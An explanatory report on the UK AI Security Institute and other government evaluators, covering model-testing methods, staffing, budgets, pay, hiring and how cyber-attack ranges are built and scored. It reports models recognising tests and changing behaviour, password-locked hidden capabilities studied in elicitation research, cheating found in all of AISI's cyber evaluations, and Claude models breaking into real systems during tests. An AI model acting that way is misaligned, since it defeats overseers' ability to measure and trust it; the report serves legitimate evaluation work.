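# Government AI safety institutes, outside evaluators and the demand for model-testing skills since 2023

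## Model testing and the work open to safety researchers before 2023

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act against the intentions of the people who build and use them. Before 2023, nearly all professional technical safety researchers worked at AI companies, nonprofits or universities. Britain founded the UK AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States and several smaller countries also set up institutes. These government bodies have mostly wanted researchers to test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

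### Kinds of evaluation

In this field, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word a little more widely, for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, adds that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release.

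The main kinds of model evaluation resemble checks on a pharmacy. A capability evaluation is like the licensing exam, which tests whether a pharmacist knows what dose of a drug kills. A propensity evaluation looks at how a model behaves when it has a choice, like checking whether the pharmacist pads the bill when nobody is looking. A safeguard test is like the owner sending in a stranger with a forged prescription to see whether the staff hand over the morphine.

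A capability evaluation might test whether a language model (an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text or code) can find an exploitable flaw in a piece of software. A propensity evaluation might record whether the model lies when given a task in which lying to the user would help. In safeguard testing, testers try to defeat the measures a developer has added to stop users from getting harmful help. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find the weaknesses before someone else does.

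In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) linked the kinds of test with a simple rule. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. An alarming capability result therefore makes the other tests urgent, because to release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended.

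In practice the categories overlap. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines "controllability" as a matter of propensity, but the example it gives under that heading is a model's capability to copy itself onto other computers.

Propensity is also harder to measure than capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a formal model. Test theory has a standard way to relate a subject's ability to a task's difficulty, but most indicators of propensity just count how often a bias appears. The paper proposes a mathematical model that covers both, and tries it on traits such as risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. A more practical problem is that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. This can undermine any evaluation, but it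 affects tests of propensity most, because a model that recognises a test can easily change how it behaves but can't easily fake an ability it lacks.

Safeguard testing has a more settled procedure, at least in published guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to first turn a usage policy into a requirement. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so", and the developer specifies which attackers it has in mind. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work (from red teaming, for instance), plans regular reassessment as new attacks appear, and decides whether all this justifies concluding that the requirement is met. The institute recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or check it.

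### Elicitation

A model may fail a capability evaluation only because the tester asked badly, so failure is weaker evidence than success. Testers therefore use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that tell the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, many attempts from which the tester keeps the best, and "scaffolds", which are programs that lead the model through repeated rounds of action and correction. These techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would. A tester who skips elicitation could therefore miss abilities that a patient criminal would find.

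METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, built its guidelines around deciding which failures show the limits of a model's abilities. It calls a failure "spurious" if the tester could easily fix it and "real" if there is no obvious fix. If a model knows how to break into a server but formats its commands wrongly, the failure is spurious, and the tester should fix the formatting before drawing any conclusion. Someone has to read the transcripts to make that judgement, which is one reason evaluation takes skilled people even when software does the scoring.

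Testers cannot easily tell whether elicitation has found all of a model's capabilities. *The Elicitation Game* trains language models to hide a capability unless the user gives a password, then checks which techniques recover it without the password. The researchers can measure how well each technique works because they know what is hidden, which nobody knows for a real frontier model. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score. The UK institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate for this reason, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, where it also acknowledged having "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit a model's full capabilities.

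### Experiments, theory and prosaic alignment

Testing models requires empirical safety skills, meaning the ability to design, run and interpret experiments on existing AI models, and to do the engineering those experiments need. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, places most technical safety work on a spectrum from such experiments to theory. People at the empirical end spend much of their time programming. Google DeepMind once judged applicants for research engineer jobs partly by whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

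Theoretical researchers in alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend) look for proofs or formal models of safe AI and run few or no experiments on current models. They might identify a property that any safe learning algorithm should have, then look for an algorithm that has it or a way to check for it. The work suits people who could enter a top doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and it needs much less engineering than experimental work. According to 80,000 Hours, it also offered fewer jobs, particularly for people who wanted to contribute to a project rather than lead one.

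Prosaic alignment tries to align AI built with today's methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Its supporters reason that learning algorithms plus a great deal of computing power might be enough to produce very powerful AI. If so, researchers can start working on the problem now. Supporters expect much of this work to remain useful even if a new idea turns up later. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, have thought this approach probably hopeless because they believe nobody will align a powerful AI without understanding intelligence far more deeply.

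Prosaic alignment research isn't necessarily empirical. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, is prosaic because it looks for alignment strategies that companies could adopt with current methods, but its work is mainly conceptual. A government that pays for tests of language models helps prosaic researchers who run experiments, but it doesn't obviously help those who work on theory.

### Who employed safety researchers around 2022

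The most detailed count for that time is *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which counted organisation by organisation and found 277 full-time technical researchers in 2022, rounded to about 300. It included only people working to reduce existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. The breakdown below groups its figures by type of employer.

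| Employer in 2022 | Largest entries | Estimated technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | DeepMind 20, OpenAI 20, Anthropic 15 | 55 |
| University groups | Center for Human-Compatible AI 25, Future of Humanity Institute 10 | 68 |
| Nonprofits | Redwood Research 12, Machine Intelligence Research Institute 10 | 48 |
| Smaller companies | Conjecture 10, GoodAI 10 | 26 |
| Independent researchers, students and others | – | 80 |

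These historical figures are rough. The count has a range of 99 to 558. A second estimate for 2022, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, has a mean of 196 and a range of 76 to 536. Both leave out academics whose work was relevant to safety but who didn't describe it that way, such as people studying how small changes to an image cause a classifier to mislabel it.

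Still, the list includes no government body and no organisation whose main business was testing other people's models. The biggest group is people outside the listed organisations, many of them working alone or still in training. A 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours guide, posted as *AI safety technical research career review*, described the work as generally a post at a major AI lab, in academia or at an independent nonprofit. The current version has nearly the same sentence, but its list of key organisations now includes the UK institute.

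### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. An Alignment Research Center team, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities. In April the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, later called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

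The government then invited other countries and the main AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The second day's session on testing was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries, not including China, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Those present agreed that governments have a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models, which the UK government described as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies.

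Britain turned its taskforce into the UK institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The British founding paper said testers were needed because most evaluation of the best models happened inside the companies that made them, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Outside testers barely existed. Shevlane and colleagues had called the supply of independent auditors "under-developed" in May, and the UK government called the market "nascent" in October.

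In her foreword, Donelan also wrote that the institute would move discussion "from the speculative and philosophical, further towards the scientific and empirical". This shows a fairly clear preference for empirical work, which favours people who can produce results from experiments. The government did not plan to fund only measurement, though. In the same paper, it warned that evaluations may have fundamental limits and promised research in directions that others had neglected.

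### Four routes from public demand to a researcher

Governments interested in testing models can employ researchers or contract the work out. A government that employs a researcher sets her priorities and needs her skills in-house. Under a contract, a public body buys a defined piece of work from an outside organisation, such as a set of test questions or a red-teaming exercise. Contracts suit experiments better than theory because the buyer has to describe the product beforehand, and theoretical results are hard to produce to a deadline.

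Grants give researchers more freedom because the funder chooses only a broad area and the researcher normally proposes the question, so theoretical work has its best chance of funding through grants.

The remaining route is a legal duty on developers to test their models, which may cost the state almost nothing in research money. A developer that must produce evidence becomes a possible customer for a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or reviews safety claims. *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) proposed safety standards that would require risk assessments drawing on tests of dangerous capabilities and controllability. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that rules could set a minimum period for testing before release, including time for outsiders. The effect of such a duty depends heavily on its wording, because if a developer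 can satisfy it with its own staff, the law creates jobs inside the company and perhaps no customers for outside evaluators. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

Official demand for measurable evidence plausibly strengthened research on language models through these four routes, but the claim needs testing, and two facts give reason for caution.

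The AI safety field was already growing fast before 2023. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of technical safety staff at about 600, double the figure for 2022, which is growth of roughly 26% a year. The 2022 count included a modelled growth rate of about 28% a year since 2000. These rates show no jump after governments entered the field, but the comparison is shaky because the newer count covers more organisations and revised the figures for earlier years upwards.

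The demand came partly from the researchers themselves. Shevlane and his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and policy institutes, and they were urging policymakers to rely on evaluations six months before the UK institute existed. Officials may have strengthened a turn towards experiments that was already under way. Finding out whether they caused it means looking at what governments paid for or required, and whether the people who did that work would have been running experiments on language models anyway.

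## The UK institute as an employer

The UK institute has probably hired more researchers than any other government body that tests frontier models, so its payroll and job adverts are good evidence of which skills officials wanted and what they would pay for them.

### Headcount

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, started hiring in July 2023. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the taskforce and now chairs the institute, recruited the first staff with an adviser to the technology secretary. One candidate doubted that the taskforce would ever recruit someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Before November, a minister told MPs that the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

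Hogarth's *Third progress report* (February 2024) announced that the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It also announced that Irving was joining. The institute measured its progress mainly by its team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 in about two months. Few people outside the leading AI companies had this experience in 2023, so the measure gave the institute an incentive to hire from those companies.

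The institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). If that figure is right, the technical team more than quadrupled in about two years.

Sources disagree about whether the institute has about 100 staff in total or about 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives it "roughly 100 employees", while an official advert from the same spring, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, puts the total at around 250. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists "100+ technical staff" and describes the policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper's figure is therefore almost certainly the technical staff alone, and more than half of the institute's staff do other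 work.

Even 100 is a lot for this field, since the largest employer in the 2022 count of technical safety researchers had 25. However, the institute didn't create 100 new experimenters. The deputy director's advert describes a recruiting team that looks for people "who would not normally be available to government", including researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies. Someone who leaves OpenAI to test models for the institute was probably already working on language models, so the move adds to the number of experimenters only if OpenAI trains or hires a newcomer as a replacement.

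### Budget

The published sums cover different periods, and it is easy to mistake a four-year total for an annual budget.

| Funding | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial £100 million for the taskforce (2023) | Not fixed | – |
| £66 million | 2025–26 | £66 million |
| £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million |
| Additional £120 million (October 2026) | Not stated | £40 million if it covers three years |

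The £66 million comes from the research budget that DSIT set for 2025–26. The £240 million comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the £240 million is part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) dates that £2 billion to 2026–27 through 2029–30. The government's announcement *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* also includes the same £240 million, so adding the figures from the announcement and the Spending Review would count it twice.

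Spread evenly over four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, slightly less than the institute was already getting. In mid-2026 the institute still gave its funding as £66 million per financial year, so the money may not be spread evenly. Either way, before October 2026 the government was planning for an institute of about the same size, or slightly smaller in real terms after inflation.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) changed that by announcing an additional £120 million for the institute. This is probably a multi-year total, because the same announcement lists £10 million "per year" for research on AI and jobs but doesn't say "per year" for the institute. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget rises to about £100 million a year.

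The New York Times also reported £360 million of government backing. That equals £240 million plus £120 million, but the article came out five months before the Treasury's announcement, so its figure must have come from something else.

### Pay

The institute pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. Ordinary civil service salaries for people who don't manage anyone don't reach the upper part of that range, so the institute adds a "technical talent allowance", which is normal taxable pay, to a civil service base salary. At the highest level in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, the base was £71,525 and the allowance was £73,475, just over half of the total. The institute justifies the allowance in the advert by placing the post outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data jobs, on the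 grounds that it requires deep expertise in frontier AI.

The split between base salary and allowance affects pensions, because the institute contributes 28.97% of the base and nothing on the allowance. By August it had raised the top base salary to £74,605 and cut the allowance by the amount of the increase. Total salary stayed at £145,000, but the employer's pension contribution rose by about £890 a year.

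The institute's technical pay is generous by civil service standards. The AI Security Institute's People Operations Lead, a non-technical post, paid £54,415 to £64,995, with the maximum just below the starting pay for the lowest technical level. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security for the whole institute gets £81,000 to £117,800. A researcher two levels below the top of the technical scale earns £105,000 to £115,000, about the most that deputy director can earn.

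The institute's maximum pay of £145,000 is very little compared with pay at AI companies. The New York Times, which converts that figure to about $195,000, reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. A $2 million package would be worth about ten times the institute's maximum, although company packages often include shares that employees receive over several years. Most recruits get less than the maximum. The institute expected to fill the June research post at £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly one level higher for an exceptional candidate.

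Companies can pay this much because investors have put so much money into them. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hogarth told peers that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. He had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the taskforce to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

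The institute could probably afford higher salaries. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. Pay is probably limited more by how far a government can let one team's salaries rise above those of its other staff.

The institute can instead offer access. Its staff test unreleased models from several competing companies, and the June advert mentions reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working through a problem) from more than one of them. An employee of one AI company would rarely see a rival's traces. The institute also promises freedom from product pressure. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, was 25 when the New York Times interviewed him, and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Some of his colleagues call their time there a government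 "tour of duty", which suggests they don't plan to stay for their whole career.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

The Civil Service Commission regulates recruitment to the British civil service, which normally requires fair and open competition. In 2024 the institute told the commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. The law lets the commission exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two bodies developed "Class Approvals", which exempt a type of job in advance. The institute could then appoint anyone who met the agreed conditions without asking permission for each person.

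The conditions included several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report on how it used the approvals. The commission started with a small number of posts, allowed more once it was satisfied with the reporting, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. It also publishes the names of the better-paid appointees. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at the institute whose appointments the commission learned of between April and October 2025, all of them temporary and approved for 24 months.

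To hire quickly, the institute therefore had to accept temporary appointments. The approvals for the first of these people run out around spring 2027, and unless the institute finds another basis for employing them, it will have to recruit replacements from the same job market.

Selection remained demanding even after approval became faster. According to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, candidates for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. They then have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership. The June research post could involve six stages. The institute doesn't make candidates describe examples from their careers in a fixed format, as the civil service usually does.

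The institute hires people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsors their visas, but applicants for non-technical jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Security clearance is harder for recent arrivals to get, because the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who has just moved from the United States may therefore get the job and a visa but be unable to join the classified discussions where her results matter most.

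Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute who now works for an American nonprofit, complained about rigid promotion structures in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He also argued that hiding candidates' names from recruiters, which is meant to make hiring fairer, can make people with rare technical skills harder to spot. This is plausible in such a small field, where a recruiter may know an applicant's papers or code but can't connect them to an anonymous form. Other civil servants might object that recruiting by reputation favours people with connections.

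### What the job adverts ask for

The 2026 adverts show a sharp divide between people who run experiments on models and people who make those experiments possible. The table separates the two jobs in the June advert for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether models recognise tests or hide their reasoning.

| Post (2026 closing date) | Required | Helpful | Experience of running models needed? |
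|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist, Model Transparency (June) | Hands-on research with language models; code for machine-learning experiments; research proposals; finding flaws in safety claims | Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings); knowledge of alignment literature; a safety mentoring programme | Yes |
| Research engineer, Model Transparency (June) | Production-quality Python; work with language models at scale; building systems for researchers | Training very large models; automating work with AI agents | Yes |
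| Technical programme manager, Cyber and Autonomous Systems (August) | Managing technical programmes; enough knowledge of frontier AI to challenge researchers | Existing security clearance; coding agents | No |
| Deputy director, Talent and Operations (April) | Senior management; recruitment; existing security clearance | Familiarity with AI safety | No |

The two research posts mainly require language-model engineering, along with the ability to supervise AI agents and check their work. None of the four posts lists biology, statistics or mathematical theory as a requirement, though a research scientist needs some statistics in practice to design experiments and analyse the results. A mathematician who had proved theorems about safe learning algorithms but never trained or tested a language model wouldn't meet the stated requirements for either research job.

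The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert doesn't ask for a background in security, even though the team tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It also explicitly doesn't require the manager to be a machine-learning researcher. An earlier advert, carried by Wired-Gov in January 2024, put more emphasis on specialist skills. The institute wanted someone to lead its cyber misuse evaluations using threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and cyber ranges (practice networks that testers can safely attack).

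The AI Security Institute's *Current openings* for 12 October 2026 suggests a similar preference for engineers. Of the four actual vacancies, one was for an engineering lead on human influence, one for a red-team researcher or engineer, and one for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. The fourth was for a senior software engineer on the chemical and biological team, which presumably needs biologists as well.

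Four posts are too few to estimate what share of the jobs requires experience with models. The commission's list of 15 senior appointments is a better sample, though it gives only job titles. Three of the 15 probably didn't need to have run models: the chief information security officer, a technical programme manager and a technical engagement lead. Four more were software engineers or managers of software engineers, who might or might not have needed it. The other eight were mainly research engineers, scientists and heads of research teams. So between a fifth and almost half of these jobs could have gone to people with no experience of running models.

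If the sample is typical of the 100 or so technical staff, which is a big assumption, about 50 to 80 of the institute's roughly 250 people have jobs that need this experience. The 2025 estimate put technical safety staff worldwide at about 600, so the institute's experimenters would be roughly a tenth of the field. That is a large share for one employer, but too small for direct employment alone to explain the field's turn towards language models.

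### Departures and missing vacancies

The institute lost two of its original leaders within months. David Krueger went back to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed by February 2024 to collaborate in some other way. Hogarth then invited researchers to apply to work with Irving, Chris Summerfield, Jade Leung and Yarin Gal. Summerfield is an Oxford neuroscientist, Leung came from OpenAI, and Gal was already a research director at the institute.

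By late November 2026 three of those four had left or stepped back. Irving was still chief scientist in June, but the careers page now calls him "Former Chief Scientist" and Gal "Former Research Director". It still quotes both men praising the institute as an employer. In June the institute named only Summerfield as research director, so Gal had probably left his post before Irving did. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on in an advisory role as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

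The directors changed as well. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted to a senior post at DSIT in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his replacement was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A year later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete as director, and in November the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) listed both de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as directors. Ilott and Leung had described the institute as a "start-up in government" in *Our First Year*, when it turned one, but neither was running it two years later.

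Some of this turnover is normal. Ilott's move was a promotion, and people on two-year appointments will often leave. But the institute recruits partly through the reputation of its senior researchers, so losing Irving may also make it harder to hire others. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite the lower pay. They call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against stretching them across too many new tasks, such as funding research or leading the public sector's adoption of AI.

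The institute advertised fewer jobs over the same autumn. On 12 October its job board had eight entries, but four of them, including the one for research director, only invited people to express interest. On 23 November, a month after the Treasury announced the £120 million, the institute stated on its careers page that it had no open technical roles.

The institute does not say on the page why no jobs were listed, so any explanation is a guess. The list may have failed to load, since the page needs scripts to display properly. If there really were no vacancies, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, although the new funds may not arrive before the next financial year begins in April 2027. The October vacancies may have closed, as the institute normally sets a deadline for each one, and the new directors may have wanted to decide on their plans before advertising more. The institute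 can approach researchers directly and appoint them under its Class Approvals without an open competition, so hiring may have continued while the page was empty.

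## How the UK institute tests a model, and the skills each step needs

The UK institute (AISI) has tested models' ability to carry out cyberattacks since 2023. One of its harder tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A test like this needs several kinds of specialist, some of whom don't need to know much about language models.

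### Choosing the threat and building the network

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might attack and how. In The Last Ones, the attacker has already got into a small company's network and directs an AI agent (a model that runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next) to take over the rest. Nobody is defending the network. Writing a threat model takes knowledge of how real criminals and hostile states operate, which security professionals have but most machine-learning researchers lack. The institute can also ask the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises British organisations on security.

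The institute then needs an environment where the model can simulate the threat. Its first cyber tests were conversations with a chatbot. Later it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real intruder has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built cyber ranges.

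Building a range is mostly security and infrastructure work. Engineers set up and connect the machines. People experienced in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) then plant weaknesses so that each step leads to the next, from a first look around the network to full control of it. Someone also has to check that the intended route works, because if it doesn't, every model will fail and the institute will learn nothing about their abilities.

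Producing the 20-hour figure takes a different kind of expertise. For its shorter cyber tasks, the institute timed human experts on just over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate. Timing people properly has more in common with experimental psychology than with machine learning, because it means recruiting experts, paying them for many hours of work and allowing for differences in their speed.

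### Getting the model to do its best

Once the range works, the testers turn to elicitation. Developers normally release models with filters that block help with hacking, but let the institute switch them off. The testers also decide how long a model may keep trying. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, which are usually a little shorter than a word. Each run of The Last Ones was limited to 100 million tokens.

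Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expects it would have done better with a larger budget. Its score is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full measure of its ability. The institute and the security company Irregular found the same pattern more widely. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that testers who use small budgets will misjudge what recent models can do.

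A small budget is sometimes still the right choice. AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold to compare models released at different times. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the tasks can't measure their limits. AISI accepts that these conditions understate what the models can do. A large part of elicitation is deciding when to keep conditions fixed and when to aim for the highest score, and people who do this well have probably spent a lot of time watching agents fail.

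### What ten runs can show

A language model doesn't do the same thing every time, so the institute repeats the attack. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

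Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three runs it finished. Those runs account for 96 steps, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, not much above Opus 4.6's average. Counting full solutions therefore gives a rather different impression from averaging steps. Whoever designs the scoring has to decide which number to emphasise, and whether 32 steps that probably differ in difficulty should all count the same.

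Ten runs is also a small sample. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result. One common method is the Wilson formula. If a model succeeds in a share p of n runs, and z is 1.96, then:

midpoint = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten runs, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The midpoint is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The table applies the formula to larger samples and adds the cost, assuming for illustration that a million tokens cost $5 and that every run uses its full budget.

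| Result | 95% interval | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 11% to 60% | 1 billion | $5,000 |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 31% to 83% | 1 billion | $5,000 |
| 30 successes in 100 runs | 22% to 40% | 10 billion | $50,000 |
| 300 successes in 1,000 runs | 27% to 33% | 100 billion | $500,000 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 costs ten times as much and shrinks the interval to a bit more than a third of its width. As a rule of thumb, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

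Whether the extra precision is worthwhile depends on the question. If a minister wants to know whether any model can complete the attack, one genuine success is enough. If she wants to know whether the new version of a model is more dangerous than the old one, ten runs of each may be too few. Two models that both had a 45% chance of success would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons, so the improvement from three to six could be luck. But the newer version also solved the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is the better explanation.

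Comparisons with older models are less reliable because Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had only five runs at the full budget, and some earlier models had none.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the institute had only two ranges in May 2026, and more runs can't fix that. A hundred runs of The Last Ones would show quite precisely how well a model attacks that one network, but not how well it attacks others. To find that out, the institute needs more networks. Security engineers have to build them, and their time may well be scarcer than tokens.

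This part of the work needs people who know statistics and experimental design. AISI has built some of that knowledge into optstop, an open-source tool it released in 2026. The tool repeats a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Reading the transcripts

Some errors in interpreting results show up only in the transcripts. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure was therefore little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

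A model may also get full marks without having the skill a test is meant to measure, if it reaches the goal by a route the designers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers can't read 100 million tokens for every run, so they use software and other language models to find the passages a person should read. The institute has released two open-source tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect also helps testers check their interpretation of a run against the transcript.

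Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after Claude models broke into real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. An earlier, faster search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group that included a fourth incident. People doing this kind of search need to know how to build a filter, how to estimate what it misses, and enough about hacking to understand what it finds.

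### Reporting the result

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. AISI did not claim that the model could beat good defences. The range has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

The institute expects undefended ranges to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models, and it plans new ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks. RAND, an American research organisation, recommended something similar in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, after its own tests suggested that capture-the-flag challenges were also becoming too easy.

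Whoever writes up the test has to explain these limits to officials and companies that want to know what to do. In this case the advice was fairly ordinary. It was to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. A more technical writer might have led with the three successful runs and mentioned the lack of defenders only in a footnote.

The institute also combined two years of evaluations in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which describes the direction of AI development for a general audience. Tracking trends requires tests that stay the same while the models change, which is the reason for the 2.5-million-token cap. Single results go out of date quickly. The doubling in Mythos Preview's success rate, if real, came from a new version of the model within weeks of the first report on it.

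### Inspect

The institute wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and made it open source in spring 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset contains the tasks and, usually, the correct answers. The solver attempts the tasks and may be a model alone or a model with instructions and tools. The scorer checks whether each attempt succeeded. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses the same three parts but calls the first one the "task".

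*Pre-Flight* (2026) is a simple example, with 300 multiple-choice questions about aviation operations. Inspect's standard solver puts each question and its options into a template and sends the resulting prompt to the model. A standard scorer then checks whether the model picked the right option, so no human or second model has to judge the answers.

Agents need a more complicated solver. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of frontier models, used an agent that comes with Inspect, limited it to 75 messages per attempt, and counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 83% by this measure (1 − 0.7⁵), so a reader comparing two reports has to know how each scored its runs.

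People outside AI safety use Inspect too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) used it to test what five models knew about threatened species. The institute also maintains Inspect Evals, a shared collection of ready-made tests that includes *Pre-Flight*.

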